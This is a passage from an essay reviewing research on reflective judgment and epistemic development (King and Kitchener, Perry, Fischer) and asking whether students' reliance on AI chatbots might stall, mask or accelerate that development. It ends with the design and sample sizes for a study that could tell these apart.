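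The choice of participants probably matters more than who dropped out. King and Kitchener matched the younger cohorts to doctoral students, which made the three groups comparable with each other but unlike most Americans of their age. Nearly all were white midwesterners. Even the broader figures may overstate the reasoning of typical high school students, since 7 of the 11 high school samples consisted of academically talented students. The rate of 0.25 of a stage per year is therefore best read as the progress of very able young people on their way through college. The much smaller gap between first-year students and seniors in the 25 studies is a better guide to ordinary students.

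### Is it just intelligence?

Verbal ability alone does not explain the interview results. In the first two years of the longitudinal study, King and her colleagues found that scores for both reflective judgment and verbal aptitude rose, but the cohorts still differed in reflective judgment after the researchers adjusted for verbal aptitude. Over ten years, changes in verbal scores could not account for the changes in reflective judgment either. This matters for anyone choosing evaluators, because an articulate candidate may still believe that the authorities must know the answer.

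Critical thinking is closer to reflective judgment. According to the University of Michigan's *The Reflective Judgment Model*, critical thinking tests usually focus on logical skills or the process of inquiry, whereas the reflective judgment interview measures what people assume about knowledge when no logical procedure can settle a question. Mines and colleagues gave 100 students the interview and two standard critical thinking tests. The interview scores correlated with each test at 0.46, and at 0.27 after they removed the effect of academic ability, so the two abilities are related but far from identical. Students at higher stages were generally better at weighing evidence and spotting ambiguous arguments.

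In an earlier study, Mary Brabeck compared women at four educational levels, from high school seniors to people with master's degrees, matched on critical thinking. The more educated women still scored higher in the reflective judgment interview. Everyone who scored above stage 4 was a strong critical thinker, but many strong critical thinkers scored no higher than stage 4. When she and Phillip Wood, a psychologist who worked with King and Kitchener, later retested 25 of the high school students, their reflective judgment had risen but their critical thinking had not. Brabeck concluded that critical thinking skills may be necessary but not sufficient for reflective judgment. If she is right, an AI company that screened evaluators with a logic test would exclude some unsuitable people but still hire many who can't choose between two valid arguments.

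None of this evidence answers Van Aalst and Katz's objection. King and Kitchener show that people who reason at higher stages justify their answers differently, but they don't show that these people solve real problems better, which Premise 4 depends on.

### Several stages at once

In King and Kitchener's data, people usually reason at more than one stage at a time. They soon abandoned the idea that a person stays at one stage until she moves up to the next. In the ten-year study, only two people's ratings stayed within a single stage. Wood calculated how often people used each stage in 1,995 ratings of individual problems from 15 studies. People who reasoned mostly at stage 3 did so about two-thirds of the time, and their other ratings were split between stages 2 and 4. Those who reasoned mostly at stage 5 did so only about half the time, and their other ratings ranged from stage 3 to stage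 7.

King, Kitchener and Wood came to describe development as a series of overlapping waves. As a student matures, she uses stage 3 assumptions less often and stage 4 assumptions more often, and stage 5 begins to appear while stage 4 is still growing. Nobody skipped a stage, for instance by using 3 and 5 without 4. A stall would therefore be a slower change in how often she uses each stage. A student who would have used stage 4 assumptions on half of the disputed questions she faced might use them on only a third. She would still produce some thoughtful essays, so her teachers could easily miss the stall.

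It is less clear whether the proportions depend on the subject. King and Kitchener report that a person's most common stage was the same on different problems 75 percent of the time, but scores on any two problems correlated only moderately, at around 0.45. Most people in a typical sample score close to 4, so a person's most common stage will often be the same on two problems even if the scores are only moderately correlated. On the Reasoning about Current Issues test, students did better on two psychology problems, about the origins of alcoholism and of homosexuality, than on problems about artificial sweeteners, the curriculum and immigration. The difference was largest among seniors and graduate students, which might mean that reasoning becomes more specialized with education, or just that many of them had studied psychology.

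Pirttilä-Backman and colleagues found more consistency among Finns, whose reasoning hardly varied with the problem or their profession, but they note that researchers increasingly expect views of knowledge to differ between subjects. *Measuring epistemic thinking within and across topics* presents a newer test built around short scenarios and treats epistemic thinking as topic-sensitive and multidimensional. Van Aalst and Katz had a similar concern about the single score. Someone may stop relying on authorities but still see knowledge as a set of unconnected facts, and an average can't show which of these views has changed. If the critics are right, AI could slow a student's growth in the subjects where she asks it for verdicts without affecting her growth in others. An overall score would then understate the harm in the affected subjects.

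The model may also reflect Western education more than human development. Brabeck noted in 1994 that the only cross-cultural comparison was between American and German students, and that researchers knew little about the lowest stages or stage 7. The Finnish studies have since added another country with a highly educated population. King and Kitchener don't claim that people everywhere go through the same stages.

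### Evidence since 2004

By 2004 King and Kitchener had stopped training and certifying interviewers and raters to concentrate on cheaper tests. Most of the interview scores available as a baseline therefore come from students in the 1970s, 1980s and early 1990s. Colleges have since admitted a wider range of students, and those students grew up with search engines and social media. If interviews in 2026 produced lower average scores than the old ones, AI would be only one of several possible causes. A better baseline would come from students who graduated just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

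Newer research supports the claim that students grow during college. *College Students' Critical Thinking* introduces the Critical Reasoning Assessment, which asks students to analyze ethical dilemmas and takes its levels from King and Kitchener's model. By the end of their first year, 42 percent of students had advanced to a higher level, and by the end of their fourth year 60 percent had. The other 40 percent finished college no higher than they began. A level on this test may not match a stage in the interview, so these results can't be converted into a yearly rate. They suggest that much of the growth happens in the first year and that a stall would do the most damage then.

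## What moves people to the next stage, and could AI remove it?

If much of the growth happens in the first year of college, something about that year presumably causes it. One possible cause, given in Premise 2, is having to reach and defend a conclusion when authorities disagree. The second part of the premise is that AI removes this cause by giving answers. Psychologists have held views like the first part for decades, but have tested them far less than the stages themselves. King and Kitchener wrote in 2004 that the educational practices behind growth remained "largely unexplored".

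### The proposed causes

Most theories of this kind of growth start from the psychologist Jean Piaget's idea that people change how they think when new information doesn't fit their existing beliefs. A student who assumes that experts know the answer has little reason to question this until two experts she respects contradict each other. Klopp, Gathen and Stark (2026), in *Epistemological Sensitization as a Short-Term Intervention to Change Epistemological Beliefs*, describe a model of what happens next. The student first doubts her assumption. She then has to want to resolve the doubt, which is unlikely unless the matter is relevant to her. Finally, she needs a way to resolve it, such as thinking it through or arguing about it with other people. Any of these steps can fail. For example, she may decide that one expert is incompetent, or not care enough to think further.

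Having to defend a conclusion gives her a reason to go through all three steps, as long as the problem is ill-structured. The University of Michigan guide to King and Kitchener's model gives an algebra problem as an example of a well-structured problem. The algebra problem has a single correct answer, and solving it does not require a student to consider other arguments or judge whether sources are reliable. She could do excellent work in algebra for years without practicing the reasoning that the reflective judgment interview measures.

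Feedback from a teacher or classmate can show her where her defense is weak, for example where she has ignored opposing evidence. But it helps only if she can understand it. Lynch and Wolcott, in *Helping Your Students Develop Critical Thinking Skills*, therefore advise teachers to match challenge with support by aiming most questions at the average student's current level and one level above. When assignments are much too hard, students do badly, and frustrated teachers go back to easy assignments that don't develop complex thinking. Felder and Brent (2004), in *The Intellectual Development of Science and Engineering Students*, also credit what students do outside class as a source of challenge.

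### What teaching experiments have found

Klopp and colleagues tested whether reading about disagreement is enough to move people to the next stage. They randomly assigned 195 German psychology students to read one of three texts about conflicting claims in psychology or, as a control, a text about learning strategies. The students answered questionnaires about the nature of knowledge in psychology just before and just after reading. One text explained why experts reach conflicting conclusions, for example because they use different methods or research on the question is still under way. On one questionnaire, students who read this text moved toward multiplicity by 0.57 standard deviations relative to the control group. None of the texts moved students toward the view that evidence can make one account better than another, but most students already agreed with that view, so their scores had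 little room to rise.

A step toward multiplicity would be progress for a dualist, but the students who read this text did not become less dualist, and a second questionnaire did not show the rise in multiplicity. Klopp and colleagues suspect that beginners took the explanations to mean that findings in psychology are arbitrary. They also cite earlier research in which psychology students moved toward multiplicity during their first semester, so ordinary courses may have the same effect.

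*Mechanisms of Epistemic Change* (2018) tested one possible remedy, showing students how to resolve a disagreement, with 185 psychology students. Some of them read about apparently contradictory studies of gender stereotyping in schools. In one version, students could resolve the contradiction by noticing the school subject, since girls faced discrimination in physics and boys in languages. One group also had to resolve it in writing. In the analysis planned in advance, none of these groups changed more than a control group that read about learning strategies. An exploratory analysis did find that students' views of knowledge about gender stereotyping changed more in these groups than in the control group, but neither the resolvable version nor the writing task had a detectable additional effect.

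The writing task is the closest that either experiment came to making students defend a conclusion, so this result is some evidence against premise 2. But one piece of writing is very little compared with four years of seminars, so neither experiment provides much evidence about what causes growth over years.

Longer teaching looks more promising. In *Advancing reflective judgment through Socioscientific Issues*, Zeidler, Sadler and colleagues (2009) taught science through disputed questions that involve both evidence and values, and asked students to support a position. The students' reflective judgment improved, with what the researchers call a moderately large effect size. That effect size measures gains within the groups taught this way, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The teaching also combined disagreement, argument and feedback, so we can't tell which of them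 helped.

Other impressive results come from research on outcomes other than stage change. CLICK's *Does teaching people about epistemic cognition improve their academic achievement* (2021) announces a meta-analysis by two of the research group's members, Brian Cartiff and Bekah Duke, who found that it does. But grades can improve without any change of stage. *Effectiveness of conceptual change strategies in science education*, a meta-analysis of 218 studies with 18,051 students, reports an average effect of 1.10 standard deviations for methods of correcting scientific misconceptions, such as confronting students with contrary evidence. Students in those studies had a correct theory to adopt. No single demonstration refutes the belief that experts always have the answer in the way that watching a heavy and a light object land together refutes the belief that heavy objects always fall faster.

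Evidence from outside experiments is even harder to interpret. Kitchener and two colleagues gave students the Reasoning about Current Issues test and asked how often they took part in various college activities. King and Kitchener report that first-year students who sought out unfamiliar experiences, or people unlike themselves, tended to grow less over the year. This appears to contradict the theory. King and Kitchener's explanation is that students with pre-reflective assumptions were less open to talking about different points of view, but also started with the lowest scores and gained the most. If they are right, the correlation is weak evidence about whether such conversations cause growth.

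The finding about openness matters more for AI because a chatbot mostly gives a student what she asks for, while a seminar exposes her to disagreement whether or not she wants it. Students who have the most to learn from opposing views may be less likely than others to ask a chatbot for them.

### What people can do with help

The psychologist Kurt Fischer argued that a person's skill always depends on the situation. He distinguished her functional level, which she shows without help, from her optimal level, the highest she shows after seeing a good example, asking questions about it and practicing. Suppose the student writing about rent control treats it as a matter of opinion when she works alone, but can explain why one study is more convincing than another after reading and discussing a good comparison. Both performances reflect her real ability, and Fischer called the gap between them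 her developmental range. He expected the functional level to rise slowly and steadily, and the optimal level to rise in spurts at certain ages, with plateaus in between. He also expected the gap to widen at higher levels.

Kitchener, Cindy Lynch, Fischer and Phillip Wood tested these ideas in a 1993 study that King and Kitchener describe in detail. Participants first took the ordinary reflective judgment interview, which measures the functional level. The researchers then showed them short statements about two of the same problems, written to represent stages 2 to 7. After each statement, participants answered questions that drew their attention to its main points, then explained it in their own words. The researchers scored accurate explanations as hits and inaccurate ones as misses. Participants then took home two statements about a different problem to think about, matched to the two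 highest stages they had managed to explain. Two weeks later, they repeated the procedure.

Participants scored higher with this support than in the ordinary interview. Even after practice, their scores had a ceiling that depended on their age. Scores at stages 4 to 6 also rose in spurts at certain ages, as Fischer had predicted. He and other researchers link such spurts to changes in the brain during late adolescence and early adulthood. If they are right, good teaching can't take a sixteen-year-old to stage 7.

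Some of the improvement probably reflects the difference between the tasks, since explaining someone else's argument is easier than producing one. The study also doesn't show that two weeks of support raised anyone's functional level. A student might understand a stage 6 argument about food additives and still defend her own opinion about immigration at stage 4.

Even so, this changes how to read the low averages among college students, because nearly all those averages come from measures of the functional level. King and Kitchener concede that such measures may make students' reasoning look worse than it is. They advise teachers to consider how much support a student had before judging the thinking in a paper, but since 2022 many students have had a great deal of support from AI that their teachers can't see.

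### Three predictions about AI

Someone who accepts the developmental research could make any of three predictions about heavy AI use.

Premise 2 suggests a stall. A fluent answer can leave out the disagreement, so the student never feels the doubt that would start her move to the next stage. If she does feel doubt, the answer also supplies a justification, so she doesn't have to work one out. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a conceptual paper, argues that people often treat such fluent output as authoritative knowledge. An experiment that predates chatbots suggests what effect this might have. According to Klopp and colleagues, Kienhues and her co-workers (2008) gave students a textbook-style account of DNA fingerprinting that mentioned no controversy, and those who had begun with sophisticated views about it moved toward naive ones. The change was brief and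 limited to one topic, but the text was much like a chatbot's answer to a short question.

Lynch and Wolcott's model of skills gives another reason to expect a stall. They hold that each step in reasoning about an open-ended problem supports the next. The first step is recognizing that the problem has no single correct answer, and someone who misses this will usually do badly at comparing interpretations and choosing among them. In their earlier research, more than 10 percent of students in an introductory master's course did not consistently show the skills of the first step. A student who goes straight to an AI's conclusion skips that step as well as the harder ones.

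The second possibility is masking, in which AI makes a student's work look more mature without affecting her functional level. Her essay on rent control might compare studies, admit uncertainty and reach a careful conclusion, while she still thinks the question is all a matter of opinion. Masking would not itself reduce the supply of evaluators, but it would make that supply look larger than it is. It could also turn into a stall, because a teacher who aims one level above the AI-assisted essays will set work that is too hard, and the student will have even more reason to give it to the AI.

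The hopeful prediction is that AI will speed up this development. A chatbot can offer much of the support Fischer lists as useful, including a high-level example, the chance to ask questions about it and repeated practice. King and Kitchener repeat a common complaint that schools and colleges provide too little of this support. A chatbot can give a student the best case against her view at any hour, for free, and explain it again if she doesn't follow. *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* proposes building AI for this purpose, as a partner that supports inquiry without claiming authority. However, if the 1993 study is right about ceilings, even excellent support would have a limited effect on younger students. Support also has to lead to unaided practice eventually, or it produces only masking.

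### How to tell them apart

Researchers could distinguish the three predictions by randomly assigning students to different kinds of AI use for several years and measuring their reasoning with and without AI help. The table shows the results each prediction implies, relative to students who did not use AI for disputed questions.

| Prediction | Work done with AI | Interview without help | Interview with examples and practice |
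|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | May look more mature | Slower growth | Possibly the same growth, if it depends mainly on brain maturation |
| Masking | Looks more mature | The same growth | The same growth |
| Acceleration | Looks more mature | Faster growth | Faster growth, up to the ceiling for the student's age |

Only the unaided interview distinguishes all three. Teachers can't distinguish them using finished assignments alone, which provide most of what universities know about their students' reasoning. Short experiments that remove AI help reveal only part of the difference.

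The supported interview would show how serious a stall was. If heavy users fell behind without help but did as well as anyone with it, they could probably catch up under a demanding employer. Catching up would be harder if they fell behind both with and without help.

Even an unaided interview could be misleading, because someone who has read hundreds of balanced AI answers may have learned to say that a question is complex and the evidence is mixed. Follow-up questions should expose some of these borrowed phrases, but a questionnaire would be much easier to pass by repeating them.

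Masking needs the fewest new assumptions of the three, because it is already widely accepted that a student can hand in work she could not have done alone. A stall requires that disagreement and argument actually cause growth, which the experiments have not established. Acceleration requires students to use AI in ways that many of them have no particular reason to choose. The pattern could also differ between students, so an average effect close to zero might hide harm to some and benefit to others.

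### One question, asked three ways

Food additives were one of the original problems in the reflective judgment interview, and titanium dioxide, a white coloring, is a good example. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the coloring safe in food because it could not rule out damage to DNA. British and Canadian regulators looked at the question and disagreed with that conclusion. A student who has to write about whether to ban the coloring therefore faces a real dispute between authorities.

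Suppose she asks an AI, "Is titanium dioxide in food safe? Just tell me yes or no." She gets an answer and perhaps a sentence of explanation. A good chatbot may mention the dispute anyway, but she doesn't need to think about it. Many people already trust others to make sure their food is safe. In public forums held by Britain's Food Standards Agency, participants did not know exactly who regulated chemicals in food, but believed "someone" was making sure it was safe.

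She could instead ask for a balanced essay that sets out both regulators' reasoning and decides which is stronger. If she reads it, she learns that experts disagree and sees an example of good reasoning about why. But the AI has weighed the evidence for her, so any criticism her teacher makes of the argument applies to the AI's reasoning rather than her own.

Or she could write, "I think it should be banned, because Europe banned it. Don't give me your verdict. Give me the best argument against mine, then tell me what's wrong with my reply." She would then have to say why one regulator's decision should count for more than another's, and she would soon need a better reason than "because Europe banned it."

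| Cause of growth | Yes or no | Balanced essay | Argument with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting experts who disagree | Mostly removed | Kept, if she reads it | Kept |
| Having to defend a conclusion | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Feedback on her own reasoning | Removed | Removed | Kept, if the AI is willing to criticize her |
| Challenge matched with support | Removed | Support without challenge | Kept, if the questions suit her level |

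The yes-or-no request resembles the conditions for a stall, the essay resembles those for masking, and the argument resembles those for acceleration. But the argument takes the most effort, and she still has an essay due Friday. She also has no position of her own to defend if she hasn't written a first draft. In a KPMG Canada survey cited by Kelly and Burkell, 45 percent of students said their "first instinct" with an assignment was to use AI rather than write a first draft themselves.

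### Calculators, navigation systems and search engines

People worried about earlier tools too, and some writers expect AI to follow the same course as the calculator. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called ChatGPT "a calculator for words". Kelly and Burkell mention a mid-1970s survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* in which 72 percent of respondents opposed giving calculators to seventh graders. Schools adopted calculators anyway, and there is little empirical evidence that they made students worse at arithmetic.

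That is reassuring about calculators, but we can infer almost nothing from it about epistemic maturation. Arithmetic is well-structured, so a student who lets a machine multiply 12 by 37 loses no practice at choosing between conflicting accounts. She would also be right to assume that the problem has one correct answer.

Navigation systems make a better comparison, because finding a route involves planning and decisions. Kelly and Burkell cite a review by Miola and colleagues (2024), which found that people who relied more on GPS knew their surroundings less well and were less confident in their sense of direction. People who navigate badly also use GPS more, so the influence seems to go both ways. Researchers who compare heavy and light users of AI will have the same trouble separating cause from effect. The comparison is limited, though, because a driver notices that her navigation system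 has failed when she doesn't arrive, while a student may never learn that an argument he accepted about rent control was poor.

Kelly and Burkell mainly argue that people acquire complex skills, including critical thinking, through practice, and that repeatedly using AI for complex work prevents that practice. This argument applies only partly to assumptions about knowledge. Practice at writing well-argued essays was not enough to change how some of Perry's students saw knowledge. If AI had written those essays, the students would have lost some skill at constructing arguments but perhaps not much epistemic growth. They would have lost more by missing the occasions when somebody challenged what they took for granted.

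Search engines are the closest comparison, since people have long used them for disputed questions. A search on titanium dioxide returns links to several sources, some of which contradict each other, and leaves the user to decide which to believe. She may open only the first link, and she may be a poor judge of what she finds. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) points out that people often need explicit teaching to evaluate the credibility of sources. A search engine therefore shows users disagreement but gives them little help in judging it, while a chatbot that gives a single verdict provides neither disagreement nor help. Much of this difference disappears when a search engine puts an AI-written summary above the links, because the user can stop reading there.

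## Has anyone measured the epistemic assumptions of AI users?

Researchers have given AI users questionnaires about their beliefs about knowledge and have looked for Perry's positions in their coursework. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study measuring the same students' epistemic assumptions before and after a long period of AI use. The existing research can show that some students use AI the way a dualist would, but not that AI is slowing their epistemic development.

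### Twelve reports written with ChatGPT

Härkki and colleagues made the most direct use of Perry's scheme, in a study of 29 student teachers taking a compulsory research skills course in Finland. In groups of two or three, the students chose a topic, designed a survey and wrote up a small research project with help from ChatGPT 3.5. Their instructors explained that ChatGPT predicts words and is not a search engine. They suggested using it for ideas, outlines and summaries, repeatedly told students to verify its output, and asked them to mark which parts of their reports came from it.

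Three researchers grouped the students' uses of ChatGPT in the 12 reports into themes, then judged which of Perry's positions each kind of behavior resembled.

| What a group did or wrote | Position it resembled |
|---|---|
| Copied an answer into the report without checking it | 1–2 |
| Said that novices like themselves couldn't question the answer | 1–2 |
| Couldn't check the sources, but thought the ideas were good | 4 |
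| Looked up a source and found that it didn't exist | 5–6 |
| Used answers only to prompt ideas of their own, so accuracy mattered less | Above 5 |

Groups most often asked a question and accepted the answer as given. Few gave ChatGPT much context. One group asked what "multi-material crafts" meant in basic education without mentioning Finland, although the subject is specific to Finnish schools. Another asked whether its research question was a good one and reported that "it said 'Yes, it is'". Only two groups had longer conversations. Despite their teachers' warnings, only two reports explicitly stated that ChatGPT's answers needed checking, and no group described comparing several sources.

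Härkki and colleagues conclude in their abstract that most students approached the task with dualistic practices. Their discussion is more cautious and places "a noticeable number" of the reports around positions 1 to 4, which include multiplicity as well as dualism. Some groups were also inconsistent. For example, the students who accepted ChatGPT's judgment that their research question was good also wrote that they still had to decide which of its concepts to use, and the researchers matched that remark to position 4. This fits King and Kitchener's finding that people usually reason at more than one stage.

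The researchers say they studied practices and did not try to identify anyone's beliefs. A student who copies an answer may believe that ChatGPT knows the truth, or she may be short of time. In a group of three, one person may have done all the prompting. Perry did not intend his scheme for group reports, and the researchers found it hard to distinguish multiplicity from contextual relativism in the reports.

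Even if all 29 students were dualists, nothing in the study suggests that ChatGPT made them dualists. The researchers did not assess the students' views of knowledge beforehand, and no comparison group did the project without ChatGPT. The assignment was also short, while Perry's students took years to move a few positions. Some of these groups would probably have copied from a textbook just as readily. Härkki and colleagues think the main challenge is students' epistemic development rather than AI itself.

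They do argue that ChatGPT's design encourages dualism, because it gives a single confident answer where a search engine lists several sources to compare. That is plausible, and they could have tested it by giving half the groups a search engine instead. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old system. One group wrote, "ChatGPT gave no sources for its answer, so we could not evaluate them". That excuse is harder to make with newer chatbots that link to their sources.

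### Heavy users report less reflection

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, studied habits that build up over many assignments. Between April and June 2025 they surveyed STEM students at five North American universities and kept 299 valid responses. Students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in AI, their routine use of it in coursework and three habits of thinking.

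| Habit | What it covers | Coefficient for routine AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Monitoring one's own understanding and noticing gaps | −0.66 |
| Critical thinking | Openness to other views, and questioning the evidence | −0.41 |
| Need for understanding | Wanting to know why something is true, not just that it is | −0.21 |

The first coefficient means that students whose routine use was one standard deviation higher scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on reflection, a strong association for a survey of this kind. Students who trusted AI more also used it more, with a coefficient of 0.64. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For example, the confidence interval for need for understanding runs from 0.09 to 0.34, but the coefficient is −0.21. Missing minus signs would explain this, but the exact sizes of the coefficients deserve some caution.

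"Reflection" here also means something different from King and Kitchener's reflective judgment. A dualist can monitor her understanding carefully by repeatedly checking whether she has learned what the textbook says. The critical thinking scale is closer to reflective judgment because it covers considering other perspectives, but the survey had no questions about how certain knowledge can be or what justifies a belief. At most, the results concern habits that might help a person mature.

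Self-reports are a particular problem for habits like these because students who seldom examine their own thinking are poorly placed to say how often they do it. Heavy users may also have heard that AI makes people lazy and rate themselves accordingly. The researchers used established scales, included attention checks and ran standard tests for distortion from collecting everything in one questionnaire. These steps can help identify careless answers, but they can't detect when students are sincerely mistaken about themselves.

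If routine AI use weakened these habits further each year, we might expect the association to be stronger among students further along in their degrees. Choudhuri and colleagues found no significant difference between lower- and upper-division students. This is only weak evidence against a cumulative effect, because both groups had used these tools for less than three years and the sample was small for comparing subgroups.

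### Do the benefits come later?

Students in China gave a more positive account. Fan and Liu (2026), in *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*, surveyed 915 students in the humanities and social sciences, who write about disputed questions more often than engineers do. About 56 percent thought AI had improved their independent thinking, 26 percent thought it had weakened it, and the rest noticed no real change. Education students were more negative than arts students, and about a third of them reported a decline. Far more students, 79 percent, said their academic performance had improved. Fan and Liu suspect that part of this improvement reflects assessments that can't distinguish AI-assisted work from learning, which would be a case of masking.

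Their most hopeful finding is that students who had used AI for more than three years were much more likely to report gains in independent thinking, creativity and motivation than those who had used it for one to three years. Reported gains were similar for students with one to two years' experience and those with two to three. Fan and Liu suggest that students may first use AI as a convenience and only later learn to think with it. If so, researchers who surveyed students early would mistake a temporary dip for lasting harm.

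Fan and Liu ran their survey in January 2025, when ChatGPT had been public for just over two years. Anyone who reported more than three years' experience must have started with earlier, much less capable tools, misremembered, or counted other software as generative AI. Results from the most experienced group therefore can't show how three years of using ChatGPT affects a student.

Fan and Liu didn't follow anyone over time either. They compared different people, which they acknowledge can't establish how individuals change. Students who found AI unhelpful may have given it up after a few months, which would leave mostly satisfied students among the long-term users. It is also unclear what students meant when they said their independent thinking had improved. A student at multiplicity could sincerely report more independent thinking because she now has more opinions, even if she is no better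 at judging between them.

### How much of the thinking students hand over

Comparing heavy and light users in a survey assumes that heavy users rely on AI in broadly the same way. *Is AI the End of Critical Thinking?*, Bounajim's 2026 dissertation at North Carolina State University, examined what students typed to a chatbot. Bounajim asked 168 undergraduates to prepare for a class discussion of "Moral Luck", an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel about blaming people for things outside their control. Bounajim randomly assigned 58 of them to a group with a chatbot, then classified 171 messages from 57 of those students.

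The classification is based on how much of the work of building an understanding a student leaves to the AI, which Bounajim calls differential epistemic delegation.

| Profile | Students | Average messages | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 28 | 1.7 | Asked only for summaries and explanations |
| Strategic | 21 | 3.3 | Asked about particular concepts or prepared for the discussion |
| Deep | 8 | 5.6 | Offered interpretations of their own at least once |

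One student in the deep group challenged the essay by asking who is to blame when a child runs into the street without looking, the child or the parents. Having to defend such a view is one of the proposed causes of growth. The 49 students in the other two groups offered no interpretations of their own in their messages, although the chatbot could have argued with them too.

The deep group had also used AI for schoolwork more often before the study than the surface group, averaging 5.6 against 4.0 on a seven-point frequency scale. The more frequent users were the ones who argued, which is evidence against treating heavy use as a proxy for using AI to get answers. Bounajim suggests that some surface users may not have known what else a chatbot could do. But eight students are too few to settle much, and although Bounajim chose the readings and tools, the students sorted themselves into the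 groups.

The messages also show only part of a student's thinking. A student who asks for one summary may then argue with it in her head or in the margin. Bounajim did not measure anyone's epistemic assumptions, and the session lasted at most 90 minutes. The study is more useful for showing what researchers should record about AI use than how that use affects development.

### Questionnaires about knowledge itself

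A few researchers have asked AI users directly about their beliefs about knowledge. For *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning* (2026), Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar matched responses from 1,048 students in an introductory physics course at a large midwestern university in the spring of 2026. The students completed a standard 30-question survey of beliefs about physical science and, a week later, chose what kind of help they wanted from a chatbot during an online activity about waves. About 52 percent wanted hints first and an answer if they got stuck, 40 percent wanted direct answers, and 8 percent wanted only hints and questions.

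The three groups scored 69.7, 67.9 and 68.8 percent. The type of help students preferred accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in scores, and the differences were not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for running several tests. If wanting direct answers were a sign of immature assumptions, the scores should have differed much more.

One part of the survey comes close to Perry's scheme. Students score low on it if they think scientific knowledge never changes or if they can't distinguish evidence from opinion. Students who wanted hints first scored highest, at 71.6, but those who wanted only hints scored lowest, at 65.9, below the students who wanted answers. These scores can't support a conclusion in either direction, because this part has just three questions and the answers barely correlated. Its reliability was 0.13, and researchers usually look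 for at least 0.7.

The result is only partly reassuring. Preferring direct answers during one extra-credit activity is different from relying on them for years. Introductory physics problems also usually have correct answers, so a mature student might reasonably want to be told the answer, yet insist on seeing both sides of an argument about rent control.

Other surveys disagree about whether people's beliefs about knowledge are related to their use of AI. Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar describe one by Brändle and colleagues that found no significant correlation between the two, although late users of AI had more elaborate beliefs than early adopters, especially about where knowledge comes from. In another, by Sin and a co-author, people who depended more on authority for their knowledge were more familiar with AI, and familiarity predicted more frequent use. People who preferred to avoid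 ambiguity also used AI more. Relying on authority and avoiding ambiguity are roughly what Perry would have expected of a dualist.

Urban, Beranová and colleagues asked a representative sample of 1,289 university students what they believed about AI as a source of knowledge. They classified 40 percent as uncritical, meaning that these students trusted AI and did little to verify it, and 22 percent as critical. The remaining 38 percent were skeptical of AI in general but trusted particular answers when shown them. These students would have appeared cautious on a questionnaire about general attitudes alone.

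Trust in AI is also a poor measure of a person's view of knowledge. A dualist may distrust chatbots completely because she thinks the right answers are in her textbook, while someone who reasons at a high stage may trust a chatbot on questions where she has good evidence that it is reliable.

### Which came first?

Suppose AI has no effect on how people view knowledge. Of 100 dualist students, 70 use it heavily because they want answers and it supplies them. Of 100 students with more mature views, 40 use it heavily. In a survey of all 200, 64 percent of heavy users would be dualists, compared with 33 percent of light users. It would look as though AI had held the heavy users back.

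This is reverse causation, and several researchers assume that influence mainly runs in that direction. Rind, Bhatti and Chellappan (2026), who interviewed 13 undergraduates in Oman for *From Blind Trust to Critical Inquiry*, treat students' beliefs about knowledge as shaping how they use ChatGPT. In *From cognitive need to problematic use*, Kong, Dong and colleagues model students with a lower need for cognition (roughly, how much a person enjoys thinking hard) as more prone to problematic AI use. Choudhuri and colleagues propose the opposite direction, with routine use weakening the need for understanding. The two traits are similar, and a one-time survey would produce much the same correlation whichever model was right.

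The same doubt applies to the other findings.

| Finding | How it could arise without AI changing anyone |
|---|---|
| Heavy users report less reflection (Choudhuri and colleagues) | Less reflective students turn to AI more often |
| The longest users report the largest gains (Fan and Liu) | Enthusiasts start early and keep going |
| Frequent users argue more with a chatbot (Bounajim) | Students who like to argue find AI more useful |
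| Uncritical students rely on ChatGPT most (Urban and colleagues) | People use what they already trust |

Choudhuri and colleagues suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who hand over their thinking to AI become less able to think for themselves and so hand over more. A small initial difference between two students could then grow over four years.

Reverse causation can make AI use look harmless as well as harmful. If curious students experiment with AI the most, as may have been the case in Bounajim's small group, heavy users might look as mature as everyone else even if AI had slowed each one's maturation. A survey that finds no difference therefore can't rule out a stall.

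### What a decisive study would need

The simplest improvement would be to test students' epistemic assumptions twice, first when they arrive at university, before their study habits have settled, and again at least a year later. Both tests would have to be supervised and taken without AI. The Reasoning about Current Issues test is cheap enough to give to large numbers of students, and interviews with a smaller group would show whether they could also defend a view.

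Researchers would also need to know what students used AI for. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) offers a 20-question scale that separates strategic, instrumental, dependent and dialogic reliance. The dependent and dialogic categories seem close to the distinction between taking AI's answers and arguing with it. Because the scale relies on self-report, researchers would also want chat records, and would want to count disputed questions separately from exercises with one right answer.

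It is difficult to find a comparison group of students who don't use AI. Only about 6 percent of the UK undergraduates in Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, roughly 60 people, did not use it for assessed work, and these students are probably unusual in other ways too. It makes more sense to randomly assign students to different kinds of use. One group could carry on as usual, while the other used a chatbot that gave no answer of its own on disputed questions until the student had defended hers. Researchers would not have to make students rely on AI answers for a year, since many already do.

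The study would have to be large, because students change slowly. If answer-giving AI halved the usual first-year gain on the Reasoning about Current Issues test, which is about a third of a standard deviation, the two groups would end the year one-sixth of a standard deviation apart. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

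n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

With *d* equal to one-sixth, this gives about 565 people per group, or 1,130 in all. The number depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| AI stops the year's growth entirely | 141 |
| AI halves it | 565 |
| AI halves it, and researchers adjust for starting scores that correlate at 0.5 with final scores | 424 |
| AI halves it, and a quarter of the students drop out | 753 at the start |
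| AI reduces it by a quarter | 2,260 |

Students assigned to the demanding chatbot could open an ordinary one on their phones. If enough of them did so to halve the difference between the groups, the study would need four times as many people, or 2,260 per group, as in the last row. Assigning whole classes to the same chatbot would make switching less tempting, but the study would then need even more people, because students in the same class tend to resemble one another.

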